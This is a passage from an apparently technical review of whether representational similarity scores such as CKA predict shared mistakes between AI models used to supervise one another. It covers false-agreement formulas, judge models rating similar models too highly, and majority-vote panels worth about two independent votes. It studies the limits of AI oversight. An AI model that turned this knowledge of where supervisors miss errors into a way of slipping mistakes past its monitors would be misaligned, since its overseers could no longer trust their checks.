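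None of the four groups changed the capability of a pretrained model while keeping everything else the same. Shi and colleagues did run controlled experiments, but on small networks they trained themselves, where the training method had a large effect. They trained pairs of linear networks to reconstruct their inputs. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs met their standard for agreement on neighbors, distances or CKA, whatever the amount of training data. With a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples. In another experiment, they trained image networks with two different objectives on 500,000 images. They expected the networks to share neighbor sets, but all 64 pairs failed the test.

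If such effects also occur in large models, a rise in similarity across a family could come from changes in how developers train the larger models. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that a more capable supervisor will resemble the model it supervises more closely than a weaker one would. They also bear on this prediction only indirectly, because nearly all their comparisons pair a language model with an image or video model.

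## Comparisons of similarity with models' answers and mistakes

Braun and colleagues proved that two networks can share a representation but compute different functions, and vice versa. Any link between representation and function must therefore come from how training works in practice, so experiments are needed to find out whether models that share a representation also share mistakes.

### Correlations with behavior

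Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, found the most favorable evidence for a link between representational similarity and models' answers and mistakes. They compared 19 image models on 20 datasets. Seventeen of the datasets showed everyday objects in altered forms, such as sketches and silhouettes, and the other three covered textures, flowers and faces. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on each model's second-to-last layer and recorded the classifier's decisions on new images. They compared these decisions for each pair of models in nine ways, including which images each got wrong and which classes each confused, and averaged the results into one measure of behavioral similarity.

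Across pairs of models, behavioral similarity correlated at 0.70 with Procrustes similarity, 0.66 with CKA and 0.53 with RSA. The correlation was only 0.30 for linear regression from one model to the other and 0.22 for CCA. Neighbor overlap was not among the three measures with the highest correlations.

Much of this may come from the easy distinction between trained and untrained models. The 19 models include untrained versions of four architectures, with random weights. Bo and colleagues also measured how well each score separates pairs of trained models from pairs with one trained and one untrained model. They divided the difference between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. This separation was 3.73 for Procrustes similarity, 0.57 for CCA and at least 1.68 for every behavioral measure.

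Suppose that half of the pairs belong to each group, and that similarity and behavior are completely unrelated within each group. If the separations are a for similarity and b for behavior, the correlation across all pairs is still

correlation = ¼ab / √((1 + ¼a²)(1 + ¼b²))

With b = 1.68, this gives 0.57 for Procrustes similarity and 0.18 for CCA, compared with the reported 0.70 and 0.22. The calculation is rough and leaves out pairs of two untrained models, but it suggests that the difference between trained and untrained networks could produce most of the correlation and much of the ranking of measures. The relevant correlation is the one among trained models, because no developer would consider an untrained network as a supervisor.

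Bo and colleagues also did not hold accuracy fixed. Some of their behavioral measures correct for it, such as error consistency, also called Cohen's κ. It is 0 when two models are both right or both wrong on an image only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images. Other measures, such as the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, do not correct for accuracy, so a similarity score that merely groups accurate models together would seem to predict behavior.

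The ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues avoids most of these problems, because its test on individual outputs compared only trained networks that differed in their random seeds. Among these networks, similarity was still moderately correlated with differences in outputs. CKA's correlation was below 0.5 for the text and image models described earlier. For a network that classifies the nodes of a graph, the correlation was 0.58 for CKA and 0.42 for the neighbor measure.

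The link between similarity scores and models' answers may also be stronger when the scores are very high. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), pairs of representations with a similarity close to 1 nearly always supported similar accuracy, but so did many pairs with low similarity. The study used its own measure of similarity, not CKA. It also counted two models as functionally similar when the ratio of their accuracies exceeded 0.95, which is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes.

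### Robust classifiers that agree less

Image classifiers' internal representations can become more similar while their predictions agree less. Adversarially robust classifiers are trained on images with small alterations designed to cause mistakes, where ε is the largest alteration allowed. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that such networks learn similar representations whatever their design. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), using seven convolutional designs trained on ImageNet with ε between 0 and 3.

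As ε rose, CKA, Procrustes similarity and a neighbor measure with k=10 all rose at the second-to-last layer, but agreement (the share of ordinary images that two networks assign to the same class) fell. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, however, only the neighbor measure correlated significantly with robustness.

Robust training also lowers accuracy, which makes the fall in agreement hard to interpret. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, dropped from 75.8% to 62.8%. Two networks with independent errors would both be right on about 57% of images at the higher accuracy and about 39% at the lower one. Agreement should therefore fall even if the networks' tendency to fail together stays the same. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich point out that agreement stayed well below the maximum the accuracies allowed, but they also report that it rose relative to the range between the lowest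 and highest possible agreement. The fall is therefore weak evidence that robust networks share fewer mistakes than their accuracies imply.

Robust networks did agree more on specially altered photographs. The researchers changed each photograph until its representation in one network nearly matched that of a target photograph from a different class. These changes add mainly the features that this network uses. Agreement on the altered photographs rose with ε on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so robust networks seem to rely on more similar features even though they classify ordinary photographs differently.

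In the most informative experiment, the researchers took the networks with ε = 3 and replaced only the final classification layer, training a new one on the same representation. The new classifiers were less accurate than the old ones but agreed with each other more often, except in some pairs that included the smallest network. Agreement can rise while accuracy falls only if the two networks both misclassify more of the same images or more often choose the same wrong class.

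This change did not affect the representations or their similarity scores, but it increased the overlap in mistakes. Much of the original disagreement must have come from the final layer, which a score computed on an earlier layer cannot reflect. The result also supports the claim that networks with similar representations tend to give similar answers, including similar mistakes, when their last layers are trained in the same way.

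Bo and colleagues met that condition because they trained new linear classifiers on every model. CKA's mathematical justification, as a measure of average agreement between linear readouts, also comes from this setting. A developer who compares two finished models has no guarantee that the condition holds, because different companies may have trained the later layers in quite different ways.

### Scoring agreements and disagreements separately

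Two models could have a high overall similarity score but low similarity on the inputs where their answers differ. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich checked this for their most robust ImageNet networks by scoring images with matching predictions separately from images with different predictions. CKA, Procrustes similarity and a topology-based measure were higher on the images with different predictions. The nearest-neighbor measure was lower on them, by less than one neighbor in ten.

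In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang report a similar result for language models. They gave 800 problems to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. There were 200 problems each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the problem, before it began to answer. For each of the 91 pairs of models, they grouped the problems by how the two models had answered and computed CKA for each group.

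| Problems included | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |
| Both right | 0.897 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |

CKA was higher for different answers than for matching ones in 83 of the 91 pairs.

Neither study reports matching the groups for size, and both used CKA without debiasing. This matters because uncorrected CKA rises as the number of inputs shrinks, for the same reason that unrelated representations score above zero. Suppose that both models spread their variance evenly over γ directions and that their CKA with unlimited inputs would be t. With n inputs, the expected score is about

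CKA ≈ (γ + n·t) / (γ + n)

For γ = 100 and t = 0.60, the CKA score is 0.64 on 800 inputs, 0.73 on 200, 0.80 on 100 and 0.87 on 50. A researcher who splits one evaluation set into a large group and a small one could therefore find a higher CKA in the small group even if the models are equally similar on both.

Group size probably doesn't explain the whole pattern in the language models. At their average accuracy of 50.8%, a typical pair with independent errors would both be right on about 206 problems, both be wrong on 194 and split on 400. The formula would predict the lowest CKA for the split group, all else being equal, but the group in which both were right scored lowest. If κ were 0.3, the groups would have about 266, 254 and 280 problems, and these sizes are too similar to affect CKA much. But the real sizes vary from pair to pair, so the bias could go either way. Using debiased CKA,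 or comparing random groups of equal size, would settle the question.

For the robust image classifiers, nearest-neighbor overlap was lower on images where the networks disagreed than on images where they agreed. With k fixed at 10, this overlap tends to rise as the number of inputs shrinks. If the networks disagreed on fewer images than they agreed on, the smaller group size would have raised the overlap on the disagreements, so the real difference in local similarity may be larger than the reported one.

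The problems that two models get wrong with the same answer probably also cover a different mix of subjects from those they get wrong with different answers, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, while a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem can be any number. A group that mixes arithmetic and multiple-choice problems contains a strong contrast in format, and any two models may represent that contrast similarly, which would raise CKA.

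Even with equal sizes and content, the comparison would be weak evidence about whether similar models share mistakes. Suppose two models place every input at the same position on a line, but one accepts inputs below 5 and the other accepts inputs below 6. They disagree on everything between 5 and 6. CKA is 1 both on the inputs where they agree and on those where they disagree, because it compares how the models arrange inputs relative to each other and doesn't depend on their cutoffs. To test the inference, researchers need to check whether pairs of models with higher similarity share more mistakes.

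### Hard problems and easy ones

Usama and Chang also grouped the problems by difficulty. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. They conclude that models converge most on the problems they fail to solve.

These groups are nearly equal in size, so the sample-size objection is weak here. With γ = 100 and t = 0.80, the formula gives 0.87 for 201 problems and 0.86 for 224. Neighbor overlap was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584). When the researchers added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters to check the effect of scale, CKA was 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones. The gap was even wider in four models without instruction training, although the hard group was larger than the easy group in that comparison.

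The breakdown by subject is less convincing. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for popular misconceptions and 0.007 in common sense, but in mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). The average gap is only about 0.02 if the four subjects count equally, so the gap of 0.067 across all problems is probably due in large part to the different mixes of subjects in the hard and easy groups.

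Group size is again a concern within subjects. The hard and easy groups average only about 50 and 56 problems per subject, and Usama and Chang do not report how uneven the groups are. For γ = 100 and t = 0.70, a group of 20 problems would score 0.95 and a group of 100 would score 0.85. If hard problems were rare in science and easy ones were rare in mathematics, this bias could produce both the gap in science and its reversal in mathematics. Usama and Chang instead suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

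If the effect is real, it is worrying for supervision, because models would be most alike on the problems where a second opinion is most useful. But the grouping guarantees that most pairs of models are both wrong on most hard problems. The result therefore can't show that similar representations cause shared failures, or that pairs with higher CKA fail together more often.

### Untrained language models and later layers

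Across all 800 problems, the same study found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbor overlap was also higher between untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Untrained models have learned nothing, so shared misconceptions from training data can't explain their higher similarity.

Both untrained networks may mostly reflect similarities among the inputs, perhaps in the wording and length of the problems. Cui and colleagues proposed the same cause for image classifiers damaged by noise. Training then changes these relations differently in each model. Usama and Chang's result doesn't contradict the clear separation that Bo and colleagues found, because Bo and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, while Usama and Chang compared untrained networks with each other. But it means that even a CKA of 0.86 can arise without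 any shared learning.

Usama and Chang take the result as evidence that models converge on how they read a problem but not on how they answer it. They split each model at the layer where a linear classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. This fits the finding that the last layer caused much of the disagreement between robust image classifiers. However, another of their comparisons gives 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Their CKA for all 800 problems, 0.612, is also lower than for any group of problems drawn from all four subjects, perhaps because the comparisons cover different layers.

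Another experiment tested whether information about correctness that models share affects their answers. A classifier trained on one model's activations to predict whether its answers were correct had 66% accuracy when applied to another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activations changed 5.5% of its answers on problems that most models solved. Both effects are small, and the removal covers only information that a linear classifier can find.

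All of these activations come from the end of the problem, before the model has written anything, whereas a supervisor also reads another model's answer. Two models could represent problems similarly but differ in how they represent a flawed solution.

### Training networks to be dissimilar

If similar representations cause shared mistakes, making the representations less similar should reduce the number of shared mistakes. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, tried this with image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They trained one network normally, then trained a second to classify the images while making its representation at one chosen layer hard to predict from the first network's. During the second network's training, they kept updating a linear map to predict its activations from the first network's, and they added a penalty to its loss that increased with the share of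 variance the map explained.

In the middle of the network, the method reduced CKA between the two networks almost to zero at the chosen layer, while accuracy on new images fell by less than half a percentage point. The networks' mistakes changed much less than their representations. Error consistency was 0.52 between two normally trained networks and between 0.44 and 0.46 with the method, depending on the layer.

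The first network is about 94.7% accurate, so it misclassifies around 530 of the 10,000 test images. Based on the reported κ and accuracies, a normally trained second network used as a supervisor would also fail on about 290 of them, and one trained to be dissimilar at a middle layer would fail on about 265. If the errors were independent, the overlap would be about 30. Removing nearly all measured similarity at one layer therefore eliminated only about a tenth of the overlap beyond that level.

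When both networks were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong class (false agreement), about 76% of the time with normal training and 73% with the intervention.

The effect may have been small because similarity fell mainly at the chosen layer and its neighbors, then partly returned in later stages of the network. The last layers of both networks still had to separate the same ten classes, and both networks had trained on the same images and labels. The networks could therefore represent images differently in their middle layers and still make the same mistakes, such as classifying the same cats as dogs.

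Penalizing CKA directly had even less effect on κ. In a further set of runs with equal weight on the penalty, Wald and colleagues found κ between 0.40 and 0.45 when they penalized explained variance, and between 0.47 and 0.50 when they penalized CKA. This may be because a network can lower its CKA by changing how much variance each direction carries, without losing any information it shares with the other network. Lowering explained variance requires more, because the network has to make its activations unpredictable by any linear map. However, the lowest κ under the explained-variance penalty came with a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy.

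The experiment is still the best causal evidence for a link, since the researchers changed the representation and observed how the errors changed. It lacks one useful control, a second network trained with an equally disruptive penalty unrelated to the first network. Without that control, some of the drop in κ could come from the disruption itself. The experiment also used small image classifiers, and nobody knows whether a large language model would respond the same way.

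### The missing test on language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether CKA or neighbor overlap predicts error correlation across pairs of language models with accuracy held fixed. Developers who want to use a similarity score to choose a supervisor would need such a study.

Holding accuracy fixed is essential because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more errors. If similarity also rises with capability, as some of the surveys suggest, similarity and shared errors would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A study that controls for accuracy is feasible, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) predicts which pairs share wrong answers beyond what their capability implies, though it uses the models' written outputs rather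 than their representations.

The closest study of representations is *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, by Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026). They paired 23 language models from eight families with each other and with themselves, making 276 pairs, and computed CKA on four sets of texts. Each pair then played four games that reward cooperation and worked together on four creative tasks. In one game, one model gave a one-word hint and the other had to guess the secret word.

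To separate the effect of similarity from the qualities of each model, they fitted a regression of the form

outcome = α + β·CKA + uᵢ + vⱼ + error

The terms uᵢ and vⱼ account for the general traits of models i and j, such as overall ability, so β reflects what is specific to the pair. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated better and produced less varied ideas. The predicted number of correct guesses in the word game was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. The main effects remained after the researchers controlled for the gap between the models' scores on a general-knowledge test. In a separate analysis, CKA predicted the outcomes better than whether the models were identical, belonged to the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size.

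This suggests that CKA can help predict how pairs of language models behave, even after accounting for their abilities and family. But a model that guesses its partner's secret word from a hint won't necessarily accept its partner's false claims. Shared associations between words could help a model guess the word without affecting whether it accepts false claims. Consistent with this, the link with CKA was strongest in the early layers, where Potter and colleagues suspect that models share basic word meanings.

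The same regression could provide the missing test if researchers replaced the game results with κ, or with the rate at which both models accept the same false claim. They would also have to check the similarity scores. The lowest CKA in the study, 0.106, was between two sizes of Gemma 3, which presumably share much of their training. A few very large activations in one of them could produce a score that low, and a developer who relied on it would choose one Gemma model as an independent supervisor for the other.

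## Direct measurements of shared mistakes between possible supervisors

Developers can find out whether two models share mistakes without a similarity score, by giving both models the same questions and counting the errors they have in common. This requires questions with known answers, which are scarce in the situations where supervision matters most, so a measure that could predict shared mistakes without them would be valuable. Several groups have counted shared errors in language models, and their results show what such a measure would have to predict.

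### False agreement from two error rates and a correlation

Take a set of false claims. Let p₁ be the share that the supervised model accepts and p₂ the share that the supervisor accepts. False agreement is the share that both accept. If the errors are independent, it equals p₁p₂. Any excess over p₁p₂ is the covariance of the errors, and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation ρ. An error that occurs with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging these definitions gives the identity on which Gorbett and colleagues base their study:

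false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁)) · √(p₂(1−p₂))

In the earlier example, the error rates are 10% and 5%, so p₁p₂ is 0.5% and the standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.218. False agreement can't exceed the supervisor's 5% error rate, so the correlation can't exceed 0.69.

| Error correlation | False agreement | Share of the supervised model's errors that the supervisor catches |
|---|---|---|
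| 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.28 | 2.3% | 77% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 50% |

The formula does not include representational similarity, so CKA or neighbor overlap is useful here only if it helps predict one of the three numbers. Models with a high CKA can still give different answers.

The formula also shows why a low error correlation is not enough. If a developer replaced the supervisor in the middle row with one that accepts 15% of false claims but has an error correlation of only 0.10, false agreement would rise from 2.3% to 2.6%, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in independence. Even a supervisor with fully independent errors would share more errors than the old one if it accepted more than 23% of false claims.

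Besides measuring false agreement, a developer has to check how often a supervisor rejects true claims, because a supervisor that rejects every claim has a false agreement of zero and is useless.

### Fifteen language models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets, including simple facts, popular misconceptions and film reviews. The study covered 498 cells, each combining one pair of models with one dataset.

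They obtained each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "Yes". They also trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's last-layer activations to separate true claims from false ones. If the activations contain information about truth that the models' answers don't reflect, probes might expose errors that the answers share.

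The models tended to answer "Yes" too often, which alone raised false agreement between outputs to 30.2%. For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted the threshold for each model's output so that the output and the model's probe accepted the same number of claims. The table shows the results for probes that use the difference between the average representations of true and false claims.

| | Outputs | Probes |
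|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from the error rates alone | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to error correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Average error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Probes reduced false agreement by about a third, but nearly all of the reduction came from the probes being more accurate than the outputs. Their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors. A second type of probe, using logistic regression, gave a similar result, with false agreement falling from 14.5% to 8.8%. The probes had an advantage because they learned from labeled examples and the outputs did not, but this would not explain why the errors stayed correlated. Part of the correlation between the logistic probes' errors came from training both probes on the same examples. Training them on separate halves lowered the correlation by 0.043 and left false agreement unchanged.

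The researchers also tested whether the two models' activations together could reveal a shared error. They trained a classifier on these activations to find the false claims among those that both probes had accepted. Given one false and one true claim, it picked out the false one about 82% of the time. The same classifier did slightly better with the activations of only the better model in each pair. Ordinary truth probes reached about 90%.

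So the useful information was about each model's own mistakes, not about the relation between the models. However, the test couldn't detect any pattern that depends on how the two models' representations of a claim match, because a linear classifier on their joined activations only adds a separate contribution from each model.

### Choosing a supervisor from another family

A common precaution is to choose a supervisor from a different developer. In the same study, the average error correlation was 0.36 for probes on models from the same family and 0.26 for probes on models from different families. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With logistic probes, the correlation was also lower across families than within them (0.35 versus 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

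Two of the five families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, so they raised the error rate of those pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families. With the other probes, a gain of about one percentage point remained, but it was no longer statistically clear among models of similar size.

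Individual pairs differed far more than this, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Picking the pair with the least correlated errors did not reliably reduce false agreement either. On the simple facts, that pair had a false agreement of 4.9%, while the best pair had 0.6%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs included weaker models, whose higher error rates more than canceled the benefit of lower correlation. Even if CKA predicted error correlation perfectly, a developer who chose a supervisor for its low CKA could therefore end up with a weaker model and more false agreement.

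### A lower bound without labels

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It uses pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens, which the researchers call the consistency floor, is therefore a lower bound on false agreement.

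Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%.

The floor misses errors that don't involve a contradiction. If "smaller" is true but both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are consistent but wrong. The researchers call this a shared flip. The verdicts alone can't reveal it, because they would be the same if "larger" were true. The floor also misses cases in which one model contradicts itself and the other flips the pair.

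Depending on the dataset, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement for outputs with adjusted thresholds and 5% to 77% for probes. The 5% figure came from BoolQ, where 73% of the false agreements between probes were shared flips. A floor near zero is therefore no evidence that models make independent errors. Training models to answer contradictory claims consistently would lower the floor even if they still shared just as many errors.

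The guarantee also fails if a pair contains two true claims or two false ones, which could happen when a developer generates the pairs automatically. All the claims in this study came from fixed datasets, but a supervisor usually reads text that the supervised model wrote. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may correlate more in that setting.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

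Larger surveys have used multiple-choice questions, for which public leaderboards publish many models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

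Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all errors and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that err independently would give the same wrong answer on 0.70² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the questions they both get wrong. Much of the 60% agreement could therefore come from the questions.

Some differences between pairs are harder to explain this way. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared company added only 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. One pair of HELM models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87%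 of the questions both got wrong, so choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

Goel and colleagues built a score from models' answers that corrects for accuracy. Error consistency, or κ, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. For a supervisor that compares answers, this is misleading, since a different wrong answer would still lead it to object. Their score, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts only agreement on the same option and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option:

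CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, then averages over questions. Chance agreement depends on a₁ and a₂, the average probabilities that the models assign to the right option, and on the number of options m:

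chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

If m varies across questions, CAPA uses the average of 1/(m − 1). For two models with a = 0.7 on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. This fits the HELM result and would be a problem for supervision, because the most capable supervisors would be the least independent. But CAPA calculates chance agreement as if models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so tempting wrong answers can also raise it.

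### Hard questions or similar models

Errors can also be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones, half of the questions are hard, and the errors are independent within each half. Each model is wrong on 20% of questions overall. Both are wrong on 6.25%, compared with the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all questions, so the error correlation is 0.14.

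In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much of the measured correlation this could explain. They modeled the probability that model j answers question i correctly as Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ), where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the question is, aᵢ sets how strongly ability matters for it, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, which let them also account for tempting wrong answers. On the same two leaderboards, most of the excess correlation disappeared once they included dᵢ, and for some pairs it became negative.

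This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a misconception, the question looks hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between those models looked like noise. The correlations became visible when they added models from other developers, which answered some of the same questions differently. They conclude that they can't tell from the HELM data which explanation is right. They also prove that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain any pattern of shared errors.

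The cause of a shared error affects the remedy, but not how many errors a supervisor misses. If both models accept a false claim because it is hard, the supervisor still misses the error, and the false-agreement formula includes it like any other. If the models share errors because they are similar, a supervisor that works differently could help, and a similarity score might help to find one. If the questions are hard for every available model, replacing one model with a less similar one would help little, and the developer needs a more accurate supervisor or another kind of check.

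### Nine judges with about two votes

Developers sometimes take a majority vote among several supervisors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

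With k judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A panel's worth in votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. On two similar datasets, the panel was worth 2.3 and 2.5 votes. Human panels on the three datasets were worth 4.0 to 5.8.

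Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence of correctness than it seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, about the same as its best member's 71.8%. On another dataset, the panel's accuracy was 77.7%, below its best member's 84.2%.

The average correlation was 0.436 between judges from the same family and 0.389 between judges from different families. The highest correlation in the panel, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. These results support Gorbett and colleagues' finding that switching to a different family adds little independence.

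Kohli also partly answers the objection about difficulty. The 100 human answers measure how contentious each item is, independently of the models. Shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement left an average correlation of only 0.06, so ambiguity that people notice explains little of the 0.391. Some items may still be hard for models but easy for people. The reference answers are also debatable when people disagree, but the same nine judges were worth only 2.0 votes on preference questions with fixed answers.

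Average correlations can still understate the risk that every judge fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a comparison of 67 models, found that estimates of this risk based on pairwise correlation were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low on open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered almost every question correctly, perhaps because some model would usually pick the right option by luck. A developer who measures shared errors only on multiple-choice questions may therefore miss errors that all the models share in open-ended work.

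### Judges that reward their own mistakes

Goel and colleagues tested whether shared errors distort a supervisor's judgments. They had 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions, both as multiple choice and in free text. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The researchers computed CAPA from the multiple-choice answers and compared it with the share of free-text answers that each judge marked as right.

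Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. The correlation between similarity and marks, controlling for the judged model's accuracy, was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

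Shared mistakes can produce this pattern even if the judge has no preference for similar models, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer as right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same effect when one model's answers served as the answer key for others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. In free text, similar writing styles could also contribute, and the correlations don't separate the two causes.

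Shared errors also matter when one model trains another. In weak-to-strong generalization, a developer trains a strong "student" model on the answers of a weaker supervisor and hopes the student will outperform the supervisor. Researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues tried this training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The student gained more on tasks where its initial errors differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models.

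The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after training on the supervisors' answers, and to 86.3% after training on the correct ones. Some of the gain seems to have come from knowledge that only the supervisor had. On test questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct answers got wrong, the student trained by the supervisor was right 42% of the time. Chance differences between training runs could account for part of that figure. Goel and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

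### What the student can represent and the supervisor cannot

CAPA uses only models' answers. The best case for using representations comes from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025). It derives a quantity from the Gram matrices of supervisor and student that predicts how much the supervisor's errors will limit the student's performance.

1. From the supervisor's Gram matrix, compute a matrix P_w that picks out the part of any list of labels that a linear readout from the supervisor can learn. A direction with eigenvalue λ, after division by the number of inputs n, counts with weight λ/(λ + b), where b is the strength of the penalty on large weights.
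2. Compute P_s for the student in the same way.
3. Apply I − P_w to the true labels y, where I is the identity matrix. This leaves the part of the labels that the supervisor can't learn.
4. Apply P_s to the result. This leaves the part that the supervisor can't learn but the student could have.

The theorem concerns the gap between a student trained on the supervisor's answers and the same student trained on the true labels. For large samples, and under assumptions about how the representations' variance is distributed, the average squared difference between their predictions is about

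gap = ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

An example shows how this differs from CKA. Suppose inputs vary in three uncorrelated ways: topic, length and correctness. The student represents topic with eigenvalue 10 and the other two with eigenvalue 1. The supervisor is identical except that it doesn't represent correctness. The penalty b is 0.1, and the labels have a mean square of 1.

CKA is 101/(√101 × √102), or 0.995, whether the task is to recognize the topic or to recognize correctness. For topic, the gap is about 0.0001, so the supervisor is nearly as good as the true labels. For correctness, the gap is 0.83, because the supervisor teaches the student nothing about correctness.

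If we swap the roles, so that the supervisor represents correctness and the student does not, CKA is still 0.995 because it is symmetric, but the gap for correctness is 0. The student can't learn this task even from true labels, so the supervisor doesn't limit its performance.

CKA can also be low when the gap is small. The two networks that hold ten copies of different features had a CKA of 0.20, but their gap at the same penalty is below 0.01 for every possible task. A direction counts almost fully in P_w and P_s once its eigenvalue is well above b, whereas CKA keeps giving more weight to directions with more variance.

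The formula for the gap contains the true labels, which a developer may not have. Xue and colleagues therefore also used the largest value that ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖ can take for any labels of a fixed size. This version needs only unlabeled inputs from the task. They tested it in three experiments, each with one fixed student and many supervisors:

- 150 small transformers supervised a larger model in predicting properties of molecules.
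- 22 language models that turn text into vectors supervised another such model on questions of everyday morality.
- 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension.

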